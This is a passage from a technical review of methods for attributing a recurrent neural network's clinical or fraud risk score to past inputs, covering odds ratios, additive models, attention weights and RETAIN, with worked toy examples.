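# Attributing a recurrent model's risk score over time: methods for ranking which past inputs drove a prediction

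## The risk score, its inputs and what there is to explain

A recurrent risk model is a neural network that processes events one at a time and outputs a new risk estimate after each. Researchers have built such models to warn that a hospital patient is deteriorating, detect fraudulent card payments and monitor servers for faults. Attribution methods score how much each earlier input contributed to a given estimate, so that someone who receives an alert can check a handful of inputs instead of several hundred. Different methods often rank different inputs highest, partly for technical reasons and partly because "why is the risk high?" can mean more than one thing.

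### From input to score

At step $t$ an input $x_t$ arrives: a vector of numbers describing one event, such as a blood test or a payment. The model combines it with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a second vector in which it carries what it has kept from earlier inputs. The result is a new hidden state $h_t$, and from that the model computes the risk score $p_t$:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad p_t = r(h_t).$$

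Training fixes the functions $g$ and $r$, and the model applies them at every step. Yesterday's input can therefore affect today's score only through the hidden states. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *TimeSHAP* that this matters for explanations, while working on a model that detects bank account takeovers. A method that varies only the newest input and leaves the hidden state alone can give weight only to that input.

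Most of the clinical models in this literature are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM adds another carried vector, the cell state $c_t$, and gates that control it. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each step from the new input and the previous hidden state. With a forget gate $f_t$, an input gate $i_t$, an output gate $o_t$ and a vector of candidate values $\tilde{c}_t$, the update is

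$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Where the forget gate stays close to 1, a value can survive in the cell state for many steps; where it drops to 0, the value is gone at once. (Both vectors pass to the next step, so for an LSTM "hidden state" will mean the two together.) Ghassemi, Suresh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Clinical Events*, chose LSTMs for intensive care because signs of a condition can lie hours or days apart. Their model recomputed each patient's risk of death every hour. Among 372 test patients who died in the unit, the score crossed the alarm threshold early in 362, with a mean warning time of 92 hours, though that figure leaves out the false alarms.

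There are two ways to run such a network on an endless stream. One is to store the network's state between inputs. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (Branco, Abreu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that keeps one state per payment card. For each new payment, the system feeds the card's stored state and the payment to the network, then saves the new state, so scoring a payment takes no more computation as the card's history grows. The other way is to use a fixed window of recent inputs. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) defines its model as a function of the last $W$ time steps, and the network processes the whole window from the beginning at each new step.

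The difference is easy to overlook because an LSTM can either process windows or carry its state forward, and Kim and colleagues ran their main tests on LSTMs that process windows. But it changes what there is to explain. In a windowed model, the score can move because an old input has dropped out of the window, even if the new input is unremarkable. In a model that carries its state, the influence of an old input may fade or grow as later inputs arrive, but there is no fixed cutoff that removes it.

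### What a hospital model takes in

Hospital data arrive at irregular intervals. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) uses data on 13 variables from 10,401 stays in a pediatric intensive care unit. Staff recorded vital signs such as heart rate about once an hour, but tests that need a blood draw, such as glucose, only about once a day. Dividing such a record into hourly steps leaves most of the glucose entries empty.

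One remedy is to forward-fill, which means copying the variable's last measured value into the gap. Lipton and colleagues justify this on the grounds that staff measure fast-changing variables more often, so a value nobody has rechecked has probably not changed much. Another is to enter a zero and add a presence indicator, a separate 0-or-1 input that records whether a measurement took place. Without the indicator, a true result of zero would look like a missing one. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) uses this second design. Its inputs are the normalized result of each test (or 0 if nobody ran it), an indicator for each test, and the time since the previous event.

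The time gap has to be an input because a standard recurrent network treats all steps as equally far apart. Branco and colleagues give the example of ten identical payments, which look far more like fraud when made over ten seconds than over ten days. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2016) describes GRU-D, a network designed to use the pattern of missing values and the time between measurements.

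The network receives a single potassium result as a value, an indicator and a time gap, and an attribution method can give weight to any of them. A ranking that lists only values leaves out whatever the indicator and time gap contributed. Forward-filling creates a different problem, which Kim and colleagues illustrate with an invented case. Every value at the last step is a copy of an older one, but an ordinary attribution method still gives the copies high weights because models tend to rely on recent inputs. A clinician would want to see the actual measurement, several steps earlier.

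### Why the order for a test matters apart from its result

The decision to run a test reflects what someone thinks of the patient's condition. A blood count taken in the middle of the night often means that someone was worried.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how well these decisions predict survival, using 272 common laboratory tests and the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with the odds of surviving three years, whatever the result. In 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the orders predicted survival better than the results did, where timing included the hour, the day of the week and how often the test was repeated.

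A recurrent network can learn from which measurements were recorded, even without their results. Lipton and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize 128 diagnoses from these presence indicators alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.841. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) Their best model, which also had the results, reached 0.873, and a baseline that used only how common each diagnosis was reached 0.713. The model without results therefore achieved most of the best model's gain over the baseline. They also warn against depending on these patterns, because deploying the model in a hospital may change how doctors treat and test, and the patterns may then stop holding.

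The same concern appears in recent work on other architectures. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) note that tests drawn just before a diagnosis may belong to the workup that produced it. To test this, they excluded every complication recorded within 90 days of the last input. Their model's AUC barely changed for death from any cause (0.697 to 0.696) but fell by 0.062 for bacterial infections. Some of that drop may come from losing patients with repeated infections, so it is at best a rough measure of the workup's contribution.

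Even the value of a measurement can reflect a clinician's decision. Hardt and colleagues describe a patient whose tidal volume, the amount of air per breath, was 500 ml, a normal value that was nevertheless associated with high risk. Part of the explanation is that staff record tidal volume only for patients on a ventilator, but the association remained among ventilated patients. Doctors can set a ventilator to a target volume, commonly 500 ml, or to a target pressure, which lets the volume vary. They choose a target volume more often for serious cases, so a reading of exactly 500 ml is a sign of a sicker patient. Medication raises a similar problem. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients in shock, so it is associated with a high risk of death even though it lowers that risk. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow only laboratory results and vital signs as explanations, but the ventilator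 case shows that these can have the same problem.

### Why the score is high, and why it rose

Kim and colleagues describe two hypothetical patients whose predicted probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is 50%. One is recovering, down from 90%, while the other is getting worse, up from 10%. A doctor would treat the two situations very differently, even though the current scores are the same.

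An explanation of the present score identifies the inputs that make $p_{t_1}$ as high as it is. An explanation of the score change identifies the inputs that account for $p_{t_1} - p_{t_0}$, where $t_0$ is an earlier reference time. The two sets of inputs can have little in common. A heart rate that has been high since admission helps explain why a patient's risk is high, but not, by itself, why it rose this afternoon. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical patient whose risk climbs from 10% to 90% and then drops to 70%. At the last step, an ordinary method still highlights the inputs behind the climb because the score is still high, but the clinician wants to know what lowered it.

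Hospitals have a practical reason to focus on the change in risk. Many patients are there because they are at high risk, and staff learn to ignore an alarm that keeps sounding for a risk they already know about. Hardt and colleagues therefore consider alerts for patients whose predicted risk of death has risen by at least half and now exceeds 0.2. A doctor who gets such an alert already knows the patient and needs to know what has happened since she last looked.

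The problem also arises outside medicine. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, point out that a datacenter anomaly score of 0.80 may belong to a fault that is getting worse, one that engineers are already dealing with, or one that is clearing up. Wang (2024), in *Why did the prediction change?*, studied explanations of this kind for predicted failures of turbine brake pads.

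The choice of $t_0$ depends on the user's situation, not on the model. A doctor might use the time of the morning round, and an automatic monitor might use the time of the previous reading. Moving $t_0$ changes the explanation even when the data and the model stay the same, so an explanation of why the score rose is incomplete without $t_0$.

### Weights, and what to ask of them

An attribution weight is the number a method gives to one input at one time, and the ranking sorts inputs by this weight. Hardt and colleagues present the inputs with the highest weights as the explanation.

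Weights may have a sign, positive if the input pushed the score up and negative if it pushed the score down. Some methods produce no negative weights, and some evaluations ignore the sign and rank by size alone. A reassuring result can then appear at the top of the list, where a doctor may mistake it for one that raised the score.

Many methods also need something to compare the inputs with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people who assign blame to a cause implicitly compare what happened with a case in which the cause was absent. They define attribution relative to an input that represents this absence, such as a black image in image recognition. For a recurrent model, this input is a whole reference sequence, often called a "baseline". It might contain zeros, average values or the patient's own earlier results, and the choice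 changes how much weight each input receives.

Once there is a reference sequence, one can ask whether the weights add up. Write $p_{t_1}(x)$ for the score on the real inputs and $p_{t_1}(b)$ for the score on the reference sequence $b$. Completeness is the property that

$$\sum_t a_t = p_{t_1}(x) - p_{t_1}(b),$$

where $a_t$ is the weight of input $x_t$, summed over its features if it has several. For a score change, the corresponding demand is that the weights sum to $p_{t_1} - p_{t_0}$. A method can meet the demand for the score and fail it for the change.

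Completeness is a useful check, but it fixes only the sum of the attributions, so methods that satisfy it can still divide that sum differently. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which equals 1 for inputs of 1 and 3, using zeros as the reference. Their own method, integrated gradients, attributes the whole value to $x_1$, the input that sets the minimum. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, attribute half to each input. Both divisions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

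The cheapest way to turn weights for a score into an explanation of a change is time restriction, which Hardt and colleagues define as follows:

$$a_t^{t_0 \to t_1} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } t_0 < t \le t_1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This filter works with any method and requires no recomputation. Using it assumes that a good explanation of a change consists of recent events, which suits a doctor who wants to know what has happened since her last visit. But if the weights were complete for the score before filtering, the remaining weights generally sum to neither the score nor its change. The filter also removes older inputs whose effect grew after $t_0$.

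Two further standards apply to the ranking as a whole. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what an expert considers relevant. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two separate. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge would rely on reasoning that never took place. They conclude that human approval cannot be a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

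Faithfulness and plausibility conflict in the case of the ventilator patient. If the model had learned that exactly 500 ml marks serious cases, a faithful ranking would put that reading near the top, but a doctor would see a normal value and conclude that the explanation was faulty. Hardt and colleagues measured plausibility when they had a doctor and medical students rate explanations.

Faithfulness is harder to assess, because nobody can inspect the model's reasoning directly and compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers studying language models rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can change with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of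 input.

### A small example to carry along

Hardt and colleagues analyze their methods on a model simple enough to work out by hand, with a hidden state that follows a linear rule and a risk score equal to half its squared length. The version used from here on has a single number as its hidden state:

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0, \qquad p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}h_t^2.$$

At every step the model keeps 80% of the old hidden state and adds the new input. The inputs are 1, 1 and 2.

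| Step $t$ | Input $x_t$ | Hidden state $h_t$ | Risk score $p_t$ | Change from previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | 1.62 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.44 + 2 = 3.44 | 5.9168 | 4.2968 |

This $p_t$ is a toy score. It is not a probability, because it has no upper limit and first exceeds 1 at the second step. The score to explain is $p_3 = 5.9168$, and the score change to explain is the last one, 4.2968, from $t_0 = 2$ to $t_1 = 3$.

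The hidden state is easy to divide among the inputs. By step 3 the first input has shrunk twice and the second once, so $h_3 = 0.64 + 0.8 + 2$, one term for each input. The score is harder to divide because it squares the hidden state. Multiplied out, it contains 2.5248 from the squares of the individual terms and 3.392 from products of two different terms, and there is no obvious way to divide a product between its two inputs. Products of the third input with an earlier one account for 2.88 of the 3.392. Time restriction to the last step keeps only the third input's weight, and how much of the 2.88 that weight includes depends on the attribution method.

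## Odds ratios and other counts from past records

The simplest way to rank a patient's results needs no access to the risk model. An analyst divides each laboratory test in past patients' records into ranges and counts how many values in each range came from patients who had the outcome, such as death in hospital. These counts give each of a new patient's results a weight, and the results with the highest weights are the explanation. Hardt and colleagues tested two such weights alongside their gradient methods, and medical raters found the selected results nearly as convincing as those of the best gradient method.

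### Two ratios from one table

Suppose the records hold 11,000 values of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

| Lactate value | From patients who died | From survivors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High range | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Any other value | 800 | 9,500 | 10,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

The odds that a high value came from a patient who died are 200 to 500, or 0.4. For all other values they are 800 to 9,500, or about 0.084. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

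$$\frac{200/500}{800/9{,}500} = 4.75.$$

The second weight is a risk ratio. It divides the share of deaths among the high values by the share among all lactate values:

$$\frac{200/700}{1{,}000/11{,}000} \approx 3.14.$$

Both ratios equal 1 when a range carries no information about the outcome, but they can rank tests differently. Suppose another test has the same totals, but its high range holds 800 values from patients who died and 2,000 from survivors. The share of high values that come from patients who died is the same as before (800/2,800 equals 200/700), so the risk ratio is still 3.14. The odds ratio rises to 16 because few deaths are left outside the range. An odds ratio therefore depends partly on how low the risk would have been if the patient's result had fallen outside the range.

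Both ratios count values, not patients. A patient with thirty lactate readings enters the table thirty times, and staff retest the patients they are worried about.

Hardt and colleagues call the risk ratio the "Rothman index", which is confusing because hospitals use that name for a score of the whole patient. Rothman, Rothman and Solinger (2013), in *Placing clinical variables on a common linear scale of empirically based risk*, describe how that score's components work. For each value of a variable, such as a heart rate of 90, they computed the share of patients who died within a year of discharge, then subtracted the lowest share found for any value of that variable. They expressed this "excess risk" as a percentage, rather than as odds or a ratio, so that they could add the risks from different variables.

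The full index combines 26 variables, including nurses' assessments. It runs from 100 down to −91, with lower numbers for sicker patients, according to *Impact of Rothman index on delay of ICU transfer* (Fitzpatrick, Guck and Van de Louw, 2018). Unlike the risk ratio for a single lactate value, which has no time limit, the index discounts old results. A laboratory result loses half its weight after 24 hours and drops out after 48 (*Measuring the modified early warning score and the Rothman Index*, 2014). A patient's index can therefore improve just because an abnormal result has aged.

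### Where to cut

The counts depend on the ranges chosen. Rothman and colleagues found excess risk below 4% for heart rates between 47 and 74 beats per minute. An older bedside score, the Modified Early Warning Score, treats rates from 50 to 100 as free of risk, but in their data patients near the top of that range had a mortality risk of over 15%. A table with a single range from 50 to 100 would not show this difference. Narrower ranges would, but each would contain fewer values, making the ratios noisier.

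Missing values can also corrupt a range. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, in which a zero could mean that staff had not taken a measurement or had assumed it was normal. For heart rate, 91% of the entries were zero and none were between 40 and 120. An analyst who treated the zeros as real measurements would conclude that a heart rate of zero is a good sign.

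### Weights for a change in risk

Time restriction alone does not turn these ratios into an explanation of a change, because a heart rate that was high yesterday and is still high today produces new readings with high weights. Hardt and colleagues therefore add time-diffing, which subtracts the highest weight that the same test had up to the reference time $t_0$:

$$a_t^{t_0 \to t_1} = a_t - \max_{t' \le t_0} a_{t'}, \qquad t_0 < t \le t_1.$$

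They compare weights rather than raw values because raw values vary between patients and fluctuate within one patient. They also mention a variant that subtracts the weight of the latest value before $t_0$.

For example, three patients each have two lactate results before $t_0$ and a high one after it. A high result has a weight of 4.75. Because there are only two ranges, any other result has the reciprocal weight, 0.21.

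| Results up to $t_0$ | New result | New weight minus past maximum | New weight minus latest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 0 | 0 |
| Lower, lower | High | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| High, lower | High | 0 | 4.54 |

The first patient's lactate has stayed high, and both versions correctly assign it zero. Both also detect the second patient's new rise. The third patient arrived with high lactate, responded to treatment and has now relapsed, which a doctor would certainly want to know about. Subtracting the past maximum hides the relapse because the new value is no worse than the one at admission, but subtracting the latest weight reveals it.

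With that variant, every crossing from below looks like fresh deterioration, even if the patient's lactate is only hovering around the cut. Neither version registers movement within a range, so a lactate that triples from just above the cut still scores zero. A patient's first result on a test is also a problem, because there is no earlier weight to subtract. Leaving the new weight at 4.75 would rank a first high result above one that followed a lower result, even though the doctor knows less about whether anything changed.

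### What normalizing within a test repairs

Staff order some tests mainly for very sick patients, so even a normal result can come with a high death rate. Both ratios reduce this problem by comparing a value only with other values of the same test. In an invented example, 30% of all tidal-volume readings from ventilated patients come from patients who die, and so do 45% of readings of exactly 500 ml. The death rate for a 500 ml reading is then 5.6 times the hospital-wide rate of 8%, but only 1.5 times the rate for all tidal-volume readings. The second comparison removes the part of the risk that comes with being on a ventilator at all.

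The remaining 1.5 is still misleading because it reflects the doctors' preference for a fixed volume in serious cases. Normalizing cannot remove this confounding because it occurs within the test.

Oxygen saturation shows the same weakness in a test that nearly every patient gets. Hardt and colleagues describe a patient with presumed sepsis whose predicted risk of death rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The time-diffed odds ratio selected a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen saturation of 100%. A medical rater accepted the first two as evidence of deterioration, but not the third. The likely reason for its high weight is that ventilated patients reach 100% more often. (The patient's saturation had been 100% before as well, so time-diffing should have reduced its weight to zero. Presumably it made the top three because few other tests had risen.)

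A made-up set of 10,000 readings shows how this can happen even if the oxygen level has no bearing on survival:

| Group | Readings of 100% | Of these, from patients who died | Other readings | Of these, from patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilated | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| Not ventilated | 900 | 45 (5%) | 8,100 | 405 (5%) |
| Together | 1,500 | 225 (15%) | 8,500 | 525 (6.2%) |

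The odds ratio is exactly 1 within each group, but it is (225/1,275)/(525/7,975), or about 2.7, when the groups are pooled. An analyst could correct this by computing separate ratios for ventilated patients, but only after realizing that ventilation is the problem. For tidal volume, the analyst would have to separate the ventilator settings too.

Treatment can even reverse the direction of a weight. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that asthma looked protective.

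### A description of the data

The main objection to these weights is that they describe past patients, not the model that produced the risk score. Suppose the inputs of 1, 1 and 2 in the previous section's three-step example are results of a test with the same counts as the lactate table, and only the 2 falls in the high range. The weights are then 0.21, 0.21 and 4.75, and with $t_0 = 2$ time-diffing gives the last input 4.54. None of these numbers would change if the model kept 10% of its hidden state at each step instead of 80%, or if it did not use the third input. The first two inputs get the same weight, although by step 3 the model has discounted the first more heavily. The weights also add up to neither the score of 5.92 nor the score change of 4.30, so they do not satisfy completeness.

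How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examined the choice between two versions of Shapley values, one that credits only features the model uses and another that also credits features correlated with them. For a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years, the second version credited body mass index, which was not an input.

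They then tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, they reset each version's top-ranked features to average values for a set of loan applicants. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking that followed the model, which makes that ranking more useful to a rejected applicant. In the second, they simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that followed the data recovered more of the 40. They conclude that neither version is right in general, but they recommend following the model for most explanations, since the aim is usually to explain the model. Odds ratios follow the data even more closely than either version, because both versions start from the model's output and odds ratios do not.

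One argument for counts is that a doctor responding to an alert needs information about the patient, and a doubling of lactate is worth knowing about whether or not the network used it. Counts are also easy to check, since anyone with the records can recompute 4.75, while few clinicians could verify a gradient. In the experiment by Hardt and colleagues, the gradient methods were not necessarily more faithful than counts, because a separate model generated the alerts. The researchers acknowledge that their explanations may not be faithful to the alerts.

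The reply works for a doctor who has already decided to see the patient, but it is much weaker for one deciding whether to believe the alert. If a data-entry error set off the alert, the table would still produce three worrying results, because critically ill patients nearly always have some, and the doctor would take them as confirmation that the alert was right.

### When the counts are the model

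The objection disappears if the risk score is itself a sum of readable terms. The published Rothman Index comes close to this, since it adds up excess risks that its designers obtained by counting. It also predicts well: in *Measuring the modified early warning score and the Rothman Index*, it reached an AUC of 0.93 for death within 24 hours over 32,472 hospital visits, against 0.82 for the older bedside score. (Two of the authors worked for the company that sells it.)

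Caruana and colleagues build such sums with machine learning. Their additive model predicts the log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, as a constant plus one term for each feature and one for each of a few selected pairs of features:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that a reader can inspect to see how much each value of the feature adds or subtracts. If lactate in two ranges were the only input, and the model fitted the counts above exactly, the terms for the two ranges would differ by the log of the odds ratio, $\ln 4.75$, or about 1.56. This match no longer holds with more inputs, because training fits all the terms together. Two features that carry the same information then share the credit for it, whereas separate odds ratios would each count that information in full.

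Cutting features into ranges by hand loses some accuracy. Medical experts had divided age in the pneumonia data into ten ranges, from 18–39 to 89 and over, and had treated the other continuous features similarly. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges, its AUC was about 0.01 lower than when the model learned its own curves. The version with learned curves reached 0.858, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), so using readable terms did not reduce accuracy on this task.

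For a single patient, sorting the terms by size gives a ranking that is faithful by construction. One patient had a 93% predicted probability of returning to hospital within 30 days. The largest terms were for 40 inpatient stays in total (0.314), 19 in the past year (0.302), 10 in the past six months (0.278) and 4 in the past three months (0.214), followed by two drugs. All the terms together add up to the patient's difference from the baseline in log-odds, so one can calculate how much a short list omits. Here the top six terms add up to 1.49, less than a third of the total difference of roughly 4.8. The rest is spread over the other terms in a model that has more than 4,000.

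Experts can also repair a model whose terms are readable. If they see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, they can set that term to zero or redraw it, which changes the prediction. Deleting asthma from a table of odds ratios would change only the explanation, and a separate neural network would still score asthmatics as low-risk. In the 1990s, researchers on a pneumonia risk project rejected their most accurate neural networks because, although they could have dealt with asthma, they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that whether a pattern needs repair depends on how the model is used. The unedited model suits an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive, but not a doctor deciding whom to treat.

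Even a term that describes the model faithfully can mislead readers about causes. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves reflect correlations and would change if they added or removed features and retrained the model.

The additive form can also represent the toy score. At step 3 the score consists of three single-input terms, which total 2.5248, and three pair terms: 0.512 for the first and second inputs, 1.28 for the first and third, and 1.6 for the second and third. An additive model can list each pair as a separate term, so nobody has to divide a product between two inputs. Listing every pair becomes impractical for long records. The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 features, while a record of 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs, and a recurrent network can combine three or more inputs at once. The readmission model handles time through predefined features,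 such as the number of stays in the past six months, so its terms cannot identify which event raised the risk this afternoon.

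## Attention weights and contributions built into the model

The terms of an additive model can be read directly, but they cover only features that someone defined in advance. A recurrent network with attention computes a weight for each past event as part of computing its risk score. The weights require no extra computation, and many papers present them as an explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, warns that attention weights are not importance scores and that clinical papers commonly confuse the two. Other designs restrict the network so that a reader can see how much each input added to the score.

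### From hidden states to a score

A plain recurrent network computes its risk score from the newest hidden state alone. A network with attention keeps all its hidden states and combines them in four steps:

$$e_j = v^\top \tanh(W_h h_j + W_q q), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{k \le t} \exp(e_k)},$$

$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_j h_j, \qquad p_t = \sigma(w^\top c_t + b).$$

A small network gives each hidden state an attention score $e_j$. The query vector $q$, which some models omit, represents what the prediction is about, such as a question about a text. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_j$, which are positive and sum to 1. The model averages its hidden states with these weights, converts the average $c_t$ into log odds, and turns those into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$.

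The toy model of the earlier sections has no attention layer, so this method cannot rank the inputs behind its score of 5.92. Adding one makes it a different model. Suppose the new model's three attention scores are 1, 1 and 2. The softmax weights are then 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, and the weighted average of the hidden states 1, 1.8 and 3.44 is 2.575.

The value 0.21 is the weight of $h_1$, not of the first input, which also reaches the average through $h_2$ and $h_3$. These states still contain 80% and 64% of that input. With the attention weights held fixed, one unit of the first input adds 0.212 + 0.8 × 0.212 + 0.64 × 0.576 = 0.750 to the average.

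| Input | Value | Attention weight at its step | Effect of one unit on the average | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.21 | 0.750 | 29% |
| Second | 1 | 0.21 | 0.673 | 26% |
| Third | 2 | 0.58 | 0.576 | 45% |

The input with the largest attention weight has the smallest effect per unit. The mismatch can be more extreme in an LSTM. If the input gate stays near 0 at some event, the hidden state after it holds almost only information from earlier events, so a large weight there is not evidence that the event itself affected the score.

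Attention weights also have no sign. The hidden state $h_j$ adds $\alpha_j w^\top h_j$ to the log odds, and $w^\top h_j$ can be positive, negative or close to zero, however large the attention weight $\alpha_j$ is.

### When a new event arrives

Before the third event, the toy model had two attention scores of 1 and two weights of 0.50. The third event has a score of 2, and the old weights fall to 0.21 each, although nothing about the first two events has changed. Softmax multiplies every old weight by one minus the new event's weight, here 1 − 0.576. A doctor who compared the two lists of weights might conclude that the earlier results had become less relevant.

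This makes attention weights a poor basis for explaining a change in the score. The differences between the two lists are −0.29, −0.29 and +0.58. Such differences always sum to zero, whether the risk has doubled or halved. Time restriction would keep the 0.58, but 0.58 is a share of an average, not an amount of risk.

When attention scores are fixed, the ranking of old events by weight stays the same as new events arrive. Many models recompute the scores at each step, using the newest hidden state as the query, so this ranking can change. *Paying Attention to Attention* (2018) proposes identifying influential inputs by tracking how attention changes as a network reads a sequence. The method is meant for cases where the final weights are nearly equal and therefore uninformative. The analysis has to account for renormalization, which lowers every old weight as new events arrive, even when its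 attention score is constant.

### RETAIN's signed contributions

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) presents a network that avoids both the mixing and the missing sign. Each input is a visit to a doctor, encoded as a list of zeros and ones that marks which diagnosis, medication and procedure codes the visit contains. In ordinary attention, a recurrent network produces the vectors and a simple network produces their weights. RETAIN reverses these roles, so information from other visits can affect the weights but not the vectors.

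To make a prediction after visit $i$, it takes five steps:

1. It multiplies each visit by a matrix $E$ to get a vector $v_j = E x_j$. This is the sum of one column $E_k$ for each code present, and no other visit affects it.
2. A recurrent network reads the vectors from the newest visit back to the oldest. A softmax over its outputs gives each visit a weight $\alpha_j$.
3. A second recurrent network reads them in the same reverse order and produces a vector $\beta_j$ for each visit, with entries between −1 and 1. Choi and colleagues call these the variable-level weights, though each entry applies to one dimension of $v_j$ rather than to one code.
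4. The model adds up the weighted visits: $c_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j$.
5. It computes the log odds as $w^\top c_i + b$.

Once the weights are known, only multiplication and addition separate a code from the log odds. The total therefore splits into one term for each code at each visit:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = b + \sum_{j \le i}\sum_k \omega_{j,k}, \qquad \omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot E_k)\, x_{j,k}.$$

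The contribution $\omega_{j,k}$ can be positive or negative because $w$, $\beta_j$ and $E_k$ can all have negative entries. For example, the toy inputs 1, 1 and 2 have visit weights 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. If $E$ and $w$ are both the scalar 1 and the variable-level weights are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the contributions are 0.11, −0.11 and 0.58. Raw attention gives the first two inputs the same weight, although one raised the risk and the other lowered it.

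These contributions satisfy completeness on the log-odds scale, with a record of empty visits as the reference sequence. Every $v_j$ is 0 in such a record, so its log odds are $b$ whatever the attention weights are.

The networks read the record in reverse because of how softmax works. If they read forward, the first visit would get the same attention score at every later prediction, because they would reach it before reading anything else. Recent visits should often get more weight, so the scores would have to keep rising along the record, which Choi and colleagues consider computationally unstable for long sequences. Reading backward lets the networks compute new scores for old visits at each prediction. However, both networks must reread the whole record whenever a visit is added, whereas the fraud system of Branco and colleagues only updates one stored state.

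In its main test, RETAIN predicted heart failure almost as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network. Choi and colleagues used 18 months of codes from 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN's AUC was 0.8705, against 0.8706 for the ordinary network, 0.8624 for one with standard attention over its hidden states, and 0.790 for logistic regression on code counts. For one test patient, who had visited for skin problems before showing signs of heart disease, the contributions came mostly from the recent heart codes. When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk dropped from 24.7% to 9.0%, so the model was using the sequence.

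The formula has one important limit, which is that it holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed. Deleting a code would change its visit's vector, and with it the weights of that visit and of every older one. A contribution is therefore not the amount by which the log odds would fall without the code. The same heart patient illustrates this. When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the record, the drugs received negative contributions, but the positive contributions of the heart valve and heart rhythm diagnoses in the last visit also shrank. Part of the drugs' effect thus appears in the list under the diagnoses. (The risk fell to 21.7%, which the researchers take as a hint that proper medication helps, though treatment patterns could mislead here as they did with asthma.)

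The same approach works outside recurrent networks. *Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series* (2021) describes an interpretable version of a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate all events to one another instead of reading them in order. This version applies the final attention weights to each measurement's initial vector, before the network mixes in information from other measurements, which gives each measurement a signed contribution.

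### Does attention explain a prediction?

RETAIN's designers changed the architecture, but most users of attention just read the weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this is justified. They mainly used bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions, so each hidden state can contain information from every word. Two of their tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to detect diabetes and the other to distinguish acute from chronic anemia.

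They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance. For each word, they computed a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that word, and the change in output when they left the word out. They compared the attention ranking with the rankings from these measures using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The average agreement between attention and gradients was between 0.38 and 0.47 on the two hospital tasks and about 0.1 on a task of sorting newsgroup posts. When they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, agreement on the hospital tasks rose to between 0.68 and 0.81. This supports their suspicion that mixing in the hidden states causes the low agreement. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found the same contrast on other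 clinical prediction tasks.

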